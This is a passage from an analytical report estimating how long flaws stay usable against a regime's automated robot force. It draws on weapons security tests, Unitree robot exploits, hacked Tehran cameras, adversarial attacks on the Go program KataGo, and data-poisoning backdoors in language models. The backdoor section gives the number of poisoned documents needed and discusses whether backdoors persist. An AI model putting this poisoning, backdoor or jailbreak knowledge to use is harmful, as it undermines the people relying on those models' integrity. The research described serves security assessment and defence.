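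The list of tools is also probably incomplete. Security companies usually discover malware through automatic reports, which isolated computers don't send them. One of the 17, USB Thief, leaves no evidence on the computer it steals from, according to Trend Micro's *USB Thief Malware Targets Air-gapped Systems*. A sample of another, USBStealer, dates from 2005, but researchers didn't describe the tool publicly until 2014.

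Three of the frameworks are known only from Vault 7, a collection of leaked documents. The documents describe them as in operation between 2013 and 2016, but ESET has never found a copy of any of them in use. The leak therefore provides a small independent check on what security companies catch, and they caught none of the three. Three tools are too few to estimate a detection rate. If companies normally caught 60% of such tools, they would still miss all three about 6% of the time. But the result is consistent with companies missing most such tools.

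The estimate of access to isolated machines therefore has to rest on judgement about particular routes, and its range should be wide. Past cases support giving a capable state with years to prepare a fair chance of getting something onto an isolated network. Its chance of halting most of a force on a chosen day should be far lower, unless the machines share a supplier or an update source. For citizens without an insider, that chance should be close to zero.

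### What isolation costs the owner

An air gap keeps out the owner's fixes and monitoring tools as well as attackers. Velvet Ant's victim had this problem when it tried to remove the group. Most computers in the affected segment couldn't download clean software, and they ran several versions of Linux, so each needed replacement software that matched its version. A mistake could have locked the administrators out of working systems, so Sygnia had to build a laboratory and rehearse the recovery before touching the real machines.

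Intruders can also stay longer where nobody outside is watching. Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu* puts Velvet Ant's stay at about thirty times the 122-day median that Mandiant gives for espionage intrusions. This compares one extreme case with a median, so it doesn't show how much time isolation typically adds. GoldenJackal's four years before public exposure don't show that either, because a victim may have noticed earlier and kept quiet. In the formula for the window, poor monitoring delays $B$, the last day on which the adversary can reach the machines.

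Isolation also changes the repair date, $R$. The patch half-lives of connected systems don't apply to machines that somebody has to visit to patch, so the maintenance schedule is a better guide. If technicians visit the depots in turn at an even pace, a fix reaches half the machines in half a maintenance cycle. The table adds 40 days for writing and testing the fix, in line with Google's times for Chrome. The cycle lengths are assumptions, not measurements of isolated industrial or military networks.

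| Time to visit every depot once | Half the force repaired | Three-quarters repaired | Whole force repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 55 days | 63 days | 70 days |
| 90 days | 85 days | 108 days | 130 days |
| 365 days | 223 days | 314 days | 405 days |

Installing fixes by hand need not be slow. With monthly visits, half the force would have the fix after 55 days, compared with about 67 days if silent automatic updates took the 27 days they take on ordinary computers. A regime could also send every technician out at once in an emergency. But installing fixes by hand could be slow if the force were serviced only at a yearly overhaul, or if technicians couldn't travel during a revolt.

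Whether isolation is worth this delay depends on the attacker. If an attacker holds a secret flaw with the five-year median life from RAND's data, moving from silent updates to yearly visits adds 156 days, or about 8%, to the more than five years that the flaw stays usable. Isolation more than makes up for that delay if it cuts the attacker's chance of access by even a tenth.

An adversary who learns of the flaw only from the fix gains much more from isolation. The time from the fix's release until half the force is repaired grows nearly sevenfold, from 27 days to about 183. For the regime to be better off, isolation would then have to cut the chance of access to less than 15% of what it would be without it. Each hand-carried drive also holds a copy of the fix that someone could steal and study.

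An air gap does little or nothing to stop an insider at a depot, who already has physical access, and it gives them more time to use the flaw because isolated robots take longer to repair. Isolation therefore shifts the advantage from foreign states and ordinary citizens to people inside the security services. Those insiders might disable the robots rather than take part in a massacre, or they might be planning a coup.

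## What happened to flaws in weapons, robots and surveillance systems

Most of the figures so far come from browsers, servers and office computers. Weapons, commercial robots and street cameras are closer to an automated force, but there is far less data on them. In most publicly known cases, the owner knew about the flaw for months or years and did not fix it.

### American weapons under test

The fullest public evidence on weapons is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. GAO staff read reports of security tests that Pentagon teams had run on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed testers, senior officials and nine programme offices. The weapons were in the later stages of development, so their makers still had time to repair some flaws before soldiers received them.

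Nearly every major weapon programme tested in those years had flaws that could have compromised its mission. In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One Pentagon test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, because a determined adversary can spend months or years on a target. The methods are more informative than the times. Some teams looked up default passwords online, and in some tests just scanning a system made parts of it shut down. These shutdowns support the earlier point that crashing a machine is generally easier than commanding it.

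The finding most relevant to how long a flaw stays usable is that some weapons programmes left known flaws unrepaired. One test team discovered that a programme had corrected only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and it used the same flaws to take control. Programme officials said they had a solution but had not put it in place because of a contractor's error. In a different test, the team exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had identified. These cases show that a weapon's owner can know about a flaw, have a remedy and still leave the flaw open. GAO doesn't say how much time passed between the assessments or what share of known flaws programmes usually repair, and it may have picked these examples because they were striking, so they can't be used to estimate a repair rate.

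GAO also heard good reasons for delay. Officials from one programme said they were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing a patch could take months because changing one component can disrupt others. Some deployed weapons can receive new software only when they return to particular places. Patching a complex weapon in nine to ten weeks, the time suggested earlier for a regime with its own engineers and a single update channel, would therefore be fast.

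Operators often failed to notice the attacks. One team worked for several weeks without being detected. Another rebooted a system to imitate an attack, and the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. On a third system the intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red and people had stopped looking at it. An owner who doesn't recognise an attack can't start the repair, so the adversary has longer to use the flaw.

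The tests probably understate the number of flaws, because most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, one team had only 41 hours, and testers looked for the easiest way in instead of every way in. Some programme officials complained that testers received more information and access than a real attacker would. Officials from the test organisations and the National Security Agency rejected that complaint, arguing that a capable state has time and money that testers lack. Their argument is convincing for a hostile state but much less convincing for a group of citizens, who would have neither the design documents nor a spare weapon to practise on.

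### Whether repair has improved since 2018

In its report for 2018, the Pentagon's own test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), described attack teams having more trouble breaking into military networks. But DOT&E estimated that the improvement was not outpacing the growing abilities of likely adversaries (Edwards, 2019, *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*). According to MeriTalk, that judgement drew on 50 tests with military commands and services and nearly 70 other tests.

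In the following years the test office, DOT&E, kept finding ways to break in. For 2021, it noted that the military was using more commercial products and was therefore exposed to their flaws. A year later it saw promise in defences that assume an intruder is already inside the network, and said its own years of assessments supported that assumption. It also had too few people to imitate a hostile state properly. In 2023, according to DOT&E, relatively simple radio attacks critically disrupted missions, which is the result most relevant to machines in the field.

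These reports mostly describe how hard it was to break in, not how quickly programmes repair the flaws testers find. A search found no later figure comparable to the one in 20, so nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether known flaws in weapons now get repaired faster. One sign that the Army intends to speed up repairs is a 2026 budget plan, reproduced by HigherGov, to improve the electronic delivery of software updates to weapons already in the field.

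Evidence may also become scarcer. GAO reported in June 2026 that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited how broadly and deeply DOT&E could oversee weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* adds that this raises the risk of undocumented shortfalls, though GAO didn't identify a weapon that had reached troops with one. DOT&E had too little data to judge whether the system US Cyber Command uses for its own operations could withstand an attack. If published findings decline in the next few years, less testing could be the reason.

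### The Predator's open video link

In December 2008 American forces in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop held video from US Predator drones. They found more recordings on other militants' laptops in July 2009, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds*. The drones sent video to the ground unencrypted, so anyone with a suitable receiver could watch it. The militants used a commercial program for capturing satellite downloads, which cost as little as $25.95 according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*.

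Current and former officials told the Wall Street Journal that the US government had known of the weakness since the Bosnian campaign in the 1990s but had assumed that local adversaries wouldn't know how to exploit it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* quotes the Journal's account. The flaw therefore stayed open, with the government's knowledge, for more than a decade before anyone found evidence of its use. The recordings show only that the interceptions had begun by December 2008, so nobody knows when they started.

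The militants could watch the drones' video and might have learned from it when they were under surveillance. Officials found no evidence that anyone had taken control of a drone. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that the military had encrypted video links in key areas since the discovery and was still working to protect other systems a year later. No quick patch was available because adding encryption to an old design meant upgrading several components.

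The owner knew about this flaw from the start, so RAND's survival curve doesn't describe it. The flaw stayed usable because the owner misjudged the adversary. An automated regime might make the same mistake about its own citizens, particularly if it has spent years thinking of hackers as a foreign problem.

### Unitree's robots

The closest case to a shared flaw in police robots involved four-legged and humanoid robots sold by Unitree, a Chinese company. In May 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre contacted Unitree about a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up the robots' Wi-Fi. The flaw gave an outsider within radio range complete control, and it affected two four-legged models and two humanoid ones. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) says Unitree stopped answering in July, and the researchers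 went public on 20 September. Nine days later the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them "in the near future".

At least 121 days passed between the researchers' first report, in May, and that statement. That is slightly longer than the 96 to 119 days that outside suppliers typically take, and the fixes still had to reach the robots. The researchers also published the flaw before it was fixed, so for a time anyone could read about it but no owner could patch it. The researchers were the only known users of the exploit, and their published demonstration only restarted a robot. But police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing one of the affected models, and Makris says they ignored his attempts to warn them.

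The researchers also said that an attack using the flaw could spread by itself, with each infected robot taking over others in Bluetooth range. As of 2025, they had inferred this from the robots' design but had not demonstrated it in a fleet. Unitree stressed, according to Pandaily, that its robots are meant to work offline by default, but being offline gives little protection against an attack that arrives over Bluetooth.

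Better evidence of spread came in August 2026, from different flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid. After studying the robot for about three months, Olivier Laflamme showed that one compromised G1 could attack another, though he tried this with only two robots in the same room (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). Unitree responded much better this time, paying Laflamme $5,000 and closing the part of the problem on its central servers in about two months.

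The flaws in the robots themselves took longer to fix. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that when the details came out on 27 August, nobody had verified a release of the robot's software that fixed them. A repair on a central server protects every machine that depends on it at once, with no patch half-life, while a repair inside the robot has to reach each one. A regime whose robots depend on a central service may therefore be able to close some flaws in an hour, but that service would also be the best place for an attacker to reach all the robots.

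Whether a self-spreading attack could take over a force depends on how many others each infected robot infects. Suppose a patrol robot would infect three others while all are vulnerable, and the robots mix freely. Once more than two-thirds of the force has the fix, each infected robot infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak fades. If half the remaining robots receive the fix every 27 days, as with silent updates on ordinary computers, that takes

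$$27 \times \log_2 3 \approx 43 \text{ days}.$$

Bluetooth has a short range, and robots from different depots may rarely meet, so an outbreak could stay inside one depot. But the isolated depots in the earlier calculation would lose much of their protection if their robots passed each other on patrol. Makris also warned that an attacker could disable a robot's ability to install new software without its owner noticing. An infected robot would then stay infected after the fix came out, until somebody repaired it by hand.

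### Cameras built to watch citizens

Surveillance systems provide the only cases here in which outsiders turned an authoritarian government's own equipment against it. In the first, in August 2021, an exile group leaked footage of guards abusing inmates at Evin prison in Tehran. Iran's prisons chief accepted responsibility for the abuse, which in effect confirmed that the footage was real, but not how the group got it. The leak embarrassed the government, but the prison kept operating. Without a date for the break-in, the case doesn't show how long a flaw was open.

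In Belarus the same year, the Cyber Partisans, activist hackers opposed to the country's ruler, Alexander Lukashenko, said they had copied databases from the police and the Interior Ministry. In January 2022 they claimed to have encrypted servers of the state railway to hinder Russian troop movements. The railway attack is closer than the Evin leak to what a resistance movement would want, because it aimed to stop something. Accounts of both Belarusian attacks rest largely on the group's own claims, and the flaws behind them are undated, so the attacks can't be used to lengthen or shorten the estimate.

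The most serious reports concern Tehran's street cameras. The city installed tens of thousands of them in response to waves of protest. On 28 February 2026 Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. An Associated Press story, *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent. Israel hacked it* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), cites two anonymous people who said hacked cameras helped Israel track him. One of them said almost all the city's traffic cameras had been hacked for years. The News (2026) reprints a Financial Times report with the same claim, also from two unnamed people. They may be the same two, so the reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The Israeli prime minister's office didn't respond to the Associated Press.

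Public statements support some of the account. In 2022 a group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around Tehran and published gigabytes of footage and internal data. In September 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that all the cameras at the city's intersections were in Israel's hands. A city council member, Mehdi Abbasi, confirmed that autumn that Israel had used images from the network, according to Investor.bg's *Хакнати пътни камери са позволили наблюдение и локализация на Али Хаменей*. The officials had political reasons to blame Israel but little reason to invent a failure by their own side.

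If the anonymous sources are right, the cameras remained useful to Israel for about five months after a senior Iranian politician publicly announced that they were compromised. This is stronger evidence of how long access lasted than the claim of "years", because the start and end of the period are both dated. Neither report identifies a particular flaw. Israel might have used one flaw throughout, several in turn, stolen passwords or an insider, so years of access don't show that any single flaw lasted that long.

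Sanctions probably made repair harder. Iran has trouble buying current hardware and software, and pirated copies of Windows are common there. Such a system would have many of the flaws that Ablon and Bogart call "immortal" because nobody will ever repair them.

Russia seems to have taken the faster option, giving up some of its own surveillance because others might be using it. The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026) says Russia shut down a system protecting Vladimir Putin after the war in Iran showed how AI could help to target enemies. But Srivastava and Miller (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي.. مخاوف استغلال كاميرات المراقبة المرورية للتجسس*, cite informed sources who say the security services closed only parts of it.

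Open societies have the same weakness. Hackers broke into more than 250 cameras in Israel between April 2025 and April 2026, some of them near strategic sites, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Выявлен взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026). Israel's cyber directorate confirmed that one camera, in a chicken coop in northern Israel, had exposed troop movements. Walla's *מאות מצלמות נפרצו בישראל* (2026) reports a suspicion that Iran was behind the operation. Israeli media say that Hamas also watched army patrols through hacked cameras before its attack of 7 October 2023.

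### Why machines in the field can't be sealed off

A patrol robot can't do its job in isolation, as a laptop in a locked room can. Its owner needs a radio link to send it orders and to stop it when something goes wrong. The robot needs cameras, radar or other sensors to detect people and obstacles, and usually a satellite signal to know where it is. It also needs new maps and software. Each of these lets outside data into the robot.

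Weapon programmes have tended to overlook ways in other than the internet. Several officials told GAO that their systems were safer than others because they typically had no direct internet connection. GAO replied that radio and radar receivers also offer a way in, and DOT&E regards any exchange of information as a potential access point. Encryption helps, as it eventually did for the Predator's video. But a receiver has to do some processing before it can authenticate a signal, and any transmitter in range can reach a flaw in that processing.

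Some attacks on these channels need no software flaw. An adversary can jam a radio link or fake a positioning signal, and a robot working as designed may still stop or go to the wrong place. Such attacks fall outside the window, which depends on a flaw the owner can repair. An assessor asking whether anyone could stop the force should estimate them separately.

A regime can close some of the channels. The robotics security specialist Víctor Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep their robots on isolated Wi-Fi. A regime could also let its robots act for long periods without radio contact. But then it couldn't recall them quickly if they fired on the wrong crowd or if their commander joined a coup, and it would be slower to learn of faults.

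This changes the earlier judgement about access. Citizens without an insider have almost no chance of reaching an air-gapped network, but people in the street may stand within a few metres of a patrol robot. In its test reports, GAO uses "near-sider" for someone with physical access but no authorisation, and one weapon that kept out remote attackers failed to keep out near-siders. Ordinary people could have a better chance of reaching one robot than a foreign hacker would. They would still need a working exploit, and reaching one robot would not get them close to half the force unless the attack spread or worked through a shared server.

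### How much longer the window gets

The table gives the minimum time that each owner can be shown to have known of a problem without fully repairing it. In the Unitree rows, that time starts in the month researchers reported or found the flaw. For comparison, the central estimate of how long a regime would take to repair a flaw was nine to ten weeks.

| Case | Time without full repair | State at the end of that time |
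|---|---|---|
| Predator video, 1990s to December 2009 | More than ten years | Key links encrypted, others not |
| Unitree Bluetooth flaw, May to September 2025 | Four to five months | Fixes promised |
| Unitree G1 robot software, May to August 2026 | About three months | No verified fix |
| Tehran cameras, September 2025 to February 2026 | About five months | Reportedly still in use by Israel |

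All four are longer than the central estimate, but they aren't a fair sample. A flaw that an owner repaired in a week, before anyone used it, rarely makes the news. Long exposures also give attackers, researchers and journalists more time to come across them. If people come across flaws on random days, the average length $L$ of the exposures they find is

$$\frac{\overline{L^2}}{\bar L}.$$

If half of all flaws stayed open for one month and half for 60, the true average would be 30.5 months, but the flaws people came across would average 59. If the lengths followed RAND's exponential model, the flaws people came across would average twice the true figure.

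Other omissions have the opposite effect. The public doesn't hear of a flaw that an intelligence service is still using. Failed attacks go unreported, as with air gaps, so these cases don't show how often an adversary who knows of a flaw succeeds. The published weapon tests cover only weapons that somebody chose to test.

A ruler whose survival depends on the robots would have a stronger reason to fix flaws than the Pentagon or Unitree had. The Pentagon didn't think Iraqi militants could exploit its flaw, and Unitree sells to customers who may never ask about security. But the ruler would still face the obstacles of testing, distance and lost suppliers, and the Iranian government also had a strong reason to protect its leader.

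On balance, these cases lengthen the window estimated from office software, mainly by delaying its end. For complex field machines, it is reasonable to use six to seven months, the earlier figure for a regime that depends on outside suppliers, as the central estimate and nine to ten weeks as the fast case. For an adversary with a secret flaw, this adds about four months to a median of five years, or 7%.

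The chance that the owner learns of a flaw but doesn't repair it for years has a larger effect. On RAND's curve, half of all flaws are still secret after five years. If the owner learns of the other half, and we assume a quarter of those stay open, about 62% of all flaws remain usable instead of 50%. At the repair rate in GAO's worst example, about 97% would remain usable. The cases give no reason to change the secrecy figures, because in most of them the owner already knew about the flaw.

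These cases also give little reason to assume that an adversary who gets in can stop a force. The militants in Iraq watched video, as Israel reportedly did in Tehran, and the exile group published footage. Only test teams and researchers took control of the machines, under conditions they had largely chosen. An assessor should therefore raise the estimate of how long a flaw stays open, but not the estimated chance that somebody could use it to halt thousands of robots at once.

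## Whether flaws in trained models can be repaired like software

The estimates so far assume that once engineers understand a flaw, they can rewrite the code that contains it. But an automated regime's machines would also run trained AI models, for example to recognise people or choose a robot's next action. A trained model's mistakes come from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Engineers can rarely tell which weights cause a particular mistake, so they usually train the model further on examples of the correct behaviour. The model may then handle those examples correctly but still get similar cases wrong.

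An adversarial weakness is an unplanted flaw that makes a model fail reliably on a certain kind of input. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the model receives a particular trigger. People usually plant one by data poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the training data. RAND's survival curve covers neither, because it describes exploits for ordinary software.

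### A champion that loses to a weak player

The best measurements of how well repairs to trained models work come from the board game Go. Researchers can play hundreds of games against a repaired program and count how often an attack still wins.

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it searches more steps. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat it. This attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. The attacker lost to amateurs. It beat KataGo by leading it to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above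 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals practised with it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. A flaw in a model, like one in software, can therefore go unnoticed for years despite heavy use.

Their first attack exploited a simpler mistake. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The attack lost all 1,000 test games against this version, which played about as well as before. This was an ordinary software repair that left the model itself unchanged. A similar rule for rings would have to judge whether each ring was safe, which is what the network gets wrong.

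### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began retraining it against the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained such rings. The attack's success fell steadily, and by May 2023 it won none of 50 games, even with KataGo limited to 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the repaired network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

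Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on later networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. Against the December 2023 version, a new ring attack won 65% of games at 4,096 search steps and, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, 27% at 65,536. An attack that didn't use rings won 91% at 512 steps. Wu added positions from both attacks to the training in February 2024. Another ring attack then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 steps. The paper's headline figure for this defence is a recovery from 0% to 92%, presumably with less search.

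They also tried much heavier retraining. In each of nine rounds, they trained an attacker against KataGo, then retrained KataGo with 18% of its games played against that attacker. The final version lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had met. After one more round of training, the attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 steps. An attacker trained separately won 81% at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096.

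The third repair replaced the network's design. KataGo's network combined information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. The program reached top human level but had the same weakness.

The table gives the attacker's win rate, with KataGo's or its replacement's search steps per move in brackets where they apply.

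| Defence | Original ring attack | Ring attack after further training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% (4,096) | Not needed |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| More ring positions, May 2024 | 0% | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% (65,536) |
| Transformer design | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because more search makes an attack harder. But the original attack won few or no games against each of the four defences, and an attacker who could train against the defended program succeeded again. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but defending against new ones remains an open problem.

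### Where the Go repair stands in 2026

In an interview Go Magic published in March 2026, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI, and the Logic of Programming*, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because he kept adding examples. He still considers it an unsolved research problem. Rings vary in size, in what they enclose and in how they interact with the groups around them, so there are too many combinations to cover with examples, whereas people usually grasp the idea after seeing a few.

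Wu's account fits the experiments, but nobody seems to have published a new attack on a KataGo network from after May 2024. The current version may therefore be much harder to beat than the last one researchers tested. By May 2024 the weakness had survived about 17 months of deliberate attempts to fix it, and according to Wu, some of it has survived more than three years.

Other designs may help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network mixing the two designs resisted the ring attack better than a conventional one. KataGo moved to a transformer network in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that its servers were using the new network within about a week of its release. This shows how quickly an owner can replace a model that runs on central servers.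 The notice doesn't mention the ring weakness, and the earlier transformer experiment is a reason not to assume the new network has fixed it.

There is less evidence from other games. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested agents that had learned small games, mostly simplified poker, against an attacker that removed some of their possible moves. Further training didn't restore their play, and the attack also worked against other agents. This is weaker evidence of a lasting flaw than the Go results, since any player does worse when an opponent can remove its best moves.

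### Whether an old attack works on a new model

An adversary who stores an attack for later needs to know whether it will still work after the next update, which depends largely on what the update changes.

Ordinary further training may not remove a flaw. The attack that beat KataGo's strongest network in 2022 also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, so the weakness had persisted through most of that training, when nobody was trying to remove it. The attack failed against a much earlier version, which had different weaknesses.

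A separately built model is a much greater obstacle. Without any adjustment, the attacker that Wang and colleagues trained on KataGo won 6.1% of games against another Go program, Leela Zero, 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and 2.5% against the transformer. These rates are low but still surprising for a player that amateurs can beat.

The attacking program mostly failed against a different model, but people who understood its method could still use it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the program's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own games against a highly ranked KataGo bot online. Others have since used the idea against at least four other Go programs. Against an automated regime, this favours an adversary with skilled people who can revise an attack over one who has only a copy of it.

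Robots that miss an update would be the most vulnerable. In the nine-round experiment, attackers generally beat the version of KataGo they had trained against and every earlier version. A robot left in storage with an old model could be open to attacks developed against that model and to most attacks developed against later ones.

### Attacks are getting harder to find

The defences in Go did make attacks harder to find. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work, says that finding the new attacks took more computing than attacking the undefended program. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more retraining could make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computing.

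In the nine-round experiment, the attackers used at most about a quarter of the computing that had gone into KataGo, the defended program, over its whole life, and one used less than 5%. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as retraining KataGo to resist them. An owner who already has a model and has seen the attack can therefore respond with relatively little computing. Most of the computing an owner needs is for finding attacks before an adversary does.

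Language models provide the most encouraging results for defenders. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other. For one model, this training reduced the success rates of three established methods for getting a model to comply with harmful requests from 45–62% to 7–25%. *GPT-Red* (2026) used a similar approach on a larger scale. Its defending models improved almost steadily at resisting prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), including on tests not used in their training.

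These are real gains, but the tests were easier than those in Go. The three established methods adapt their wording to the model being tested, so they are more demanding than a fixed list of prompts. But they are general methods, whereas the attackers that recovered in Go had trained at length against the finished defence. For image recognition, which is closer to what a patrol robot's cameras would need, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that scores on popular robustness leaderboards had levelled off. The chapter that reports this first appeared as a conference paper in 2024, so it may miss recent progress.

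Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust system, because the programs far exceed human ability and an opponent can only make legal moves. A robot on a street must handle almost anything people put in front of it. But anyone can download KataGo and play it a million times without risk. Attackers in the Go studies could also run its network on any position. Few outsiders could do that with a regime's robot unless they captured one and got its model to run.

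### Filters, longer searches and mixed forces

A regime doesn't have to repair the model if it can block the attack with an input filter, a separate program that checks what goes into the model and stops anything suspicious. Because the filter is ordinary software, the regime could distribute it as fast as any other patch. The rule against early passing worked similarly on KataGo's output and was the only complete repair in the Go studies. But when the researchers repeated their search after adding the rule, they found the ring attack. A filter against one known input could likewise leave the model vulnerable to others.

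Letting the model search longer also helps. The original attack's win rate against unrepaired KataGo fell from 97% at 4,096 search steps per move to 72% at ten million. But at ten million steps, a move takes more than an hour on a good home computer, and a robot facing a crowd has only seconds to act.

A mixture of models would probably protect a force better against a stored attack. Suppose the 10,000 patrol robots of the invented case run four separately built models, 2,500 robots to each. An attack works on 90% of the robots with the model it was made for and on 5% of the others, roughly as in Go. It would affect

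$$0.9 \times 2{,}500 + 0.05 \times 7{,}500 = 2{,}625$$

robots, or 26% of the force. That is well short of the half that people stopping a crackdown might need. It is just enough for plotters who need a quarter. With one model throughout, the attack would have affected 9,000.

The protection would shrink if all four models shared a weakness and the adversary had time to rework the attack for each. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the ring weakness comes from self-play, the training method all these Go programs share. A regime that bought four models from suppliers using the same methods and data might get less variety than it expected. It would also have to test and update all four.

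### Behaviour planted during training

The main recent evidence on backdoors comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A hundred weren't enough to plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

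The planted behaviour was simple: the model produced gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and wrote normally otherwise. In smaller experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, or made an already trained model comply with harmful requests. None of the models controlled a machine. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour, such as taking harmful actions in a particular situation, would need more documents. The figure of 250 therefore can't be used to estimate how hard it would be to plant a command that halts a robot.

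They also leave largely open whether backdoors can be removed. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but the speed varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in, and three cases were too few to explain why. They did not test whether a backdoor from early training survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable product, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. One previous study found that gibberish backdoors survived such training, but its larger models were trained on less text than usual. Another found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but its researchers had added the backdoors at a later stage.

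Replacing the model may not remove a backdoor either. If a regime trains a bigger successor on the same uncleaned data, the same few hundred documents could plant the behaviour again, since the number needed hardly grows with model size. This is an inference from Souly and colleagues' results, as they didn't test successive generations of a model. A successor built by further training the old weights would start with the backdoor.

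The regime might also never learn that there is a flaw to repair. A poisoned model behaves normally in routine tests, and in the smaller experiments even phrases similar to the trigger usually had no effect. A backdoor could then last as long as the regime keeps using models derived from the poisoned data, which might be many years.

A backdoor would mostly benefit people with early access, such as a supplier, an insider or a foreign state. Citizens who turn against a government later can't change what its models have already learned. Outsiders can place text on the public web, where much training data comes from, but they would have to do so well before they needed the backdoor and would have no easy way to check that it had worked.

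### How long to assume a model flaw lasts

Suppose a regime replaces its model every $T$ months and each replacement has a chance $q$ of stopping a stored attack. If the adversary finishes the attack at a random point between replacements, its average life is

$$T\left(\frac{1}{q} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

If a separately built model replaces the old one every year, and each replacement has a 95% chance ($q$) of stopping the attack, the flaw stays usable for about 6.6 months on average. If each "new" model is only the old one with some further training, $q$ might be 20%, and the average rises to four and a half years. That 20% is an assumption. The Go studies show that an attack can keep working through long stretches of ordinary training, but they don't measure how often an update stops it.

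An adversary who can rework the attack has a different problem. If the rework takes $d$ months after each replacement, and $d$ is shorter than $T$, the adversary has a working attack for a share of the time equal to

$$1 - \frac{d}{T}.$$

If the regime replaces the model once a year and the adversary needs two months to rework the attack each time, the attack is usable 83% of the time. With monthly replacement, the adversary would never have a working attack, because each model would be replaced before the rework was finished.

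The Go results suggest that the computing needn't take long. The attacker that recovered to 47% needed about 1,155 days of further training on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip, or roughly 12 days on a hundred of them. Getting a copy of the regime's new model would probably take longer. But the regime would have to test each new model before trusting it with weapons, so it seems unlikely to replace the models in its armed robots every month.

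The evidence suggests that an adversarial weakness outlasts many updates. Retraining and a new design both failed to remove the weakness in a Go-playing program, whose developer still regards the problem as unsolved. If a hostile state can obtain each new model, the assessor should assume that the weakness stays usable for years, except for a gap of one to three months after each major replacement. The length of that gap is a judgement, because no one has measured it outside Go.

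If an adversary can't test against the new model, as most opposition groups couldn't, the attack should work until the regime switches to a separately built model, or until it notices the attack and retrains against it, whichever comes first. A minor update shouldn't count as a replacement. The assessor should assume that a backdoor lasts until the regime trains a new model on data it has cleaned, but should attach wide uncertainty to that estimate, since nobody has tracked a backdoor through several generations of a working system.

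## How long a flaw lasts once it is used

The estimates so far assume that a flaw stays secret until somebody else finds it. Using the flaw leaves evidence that can reveal it much sooner. How soon depends mainly on what the attacker does, since a spy tries to leave everything working, while someone who halts thousands of robots can't hide the attack.

### Quiet use

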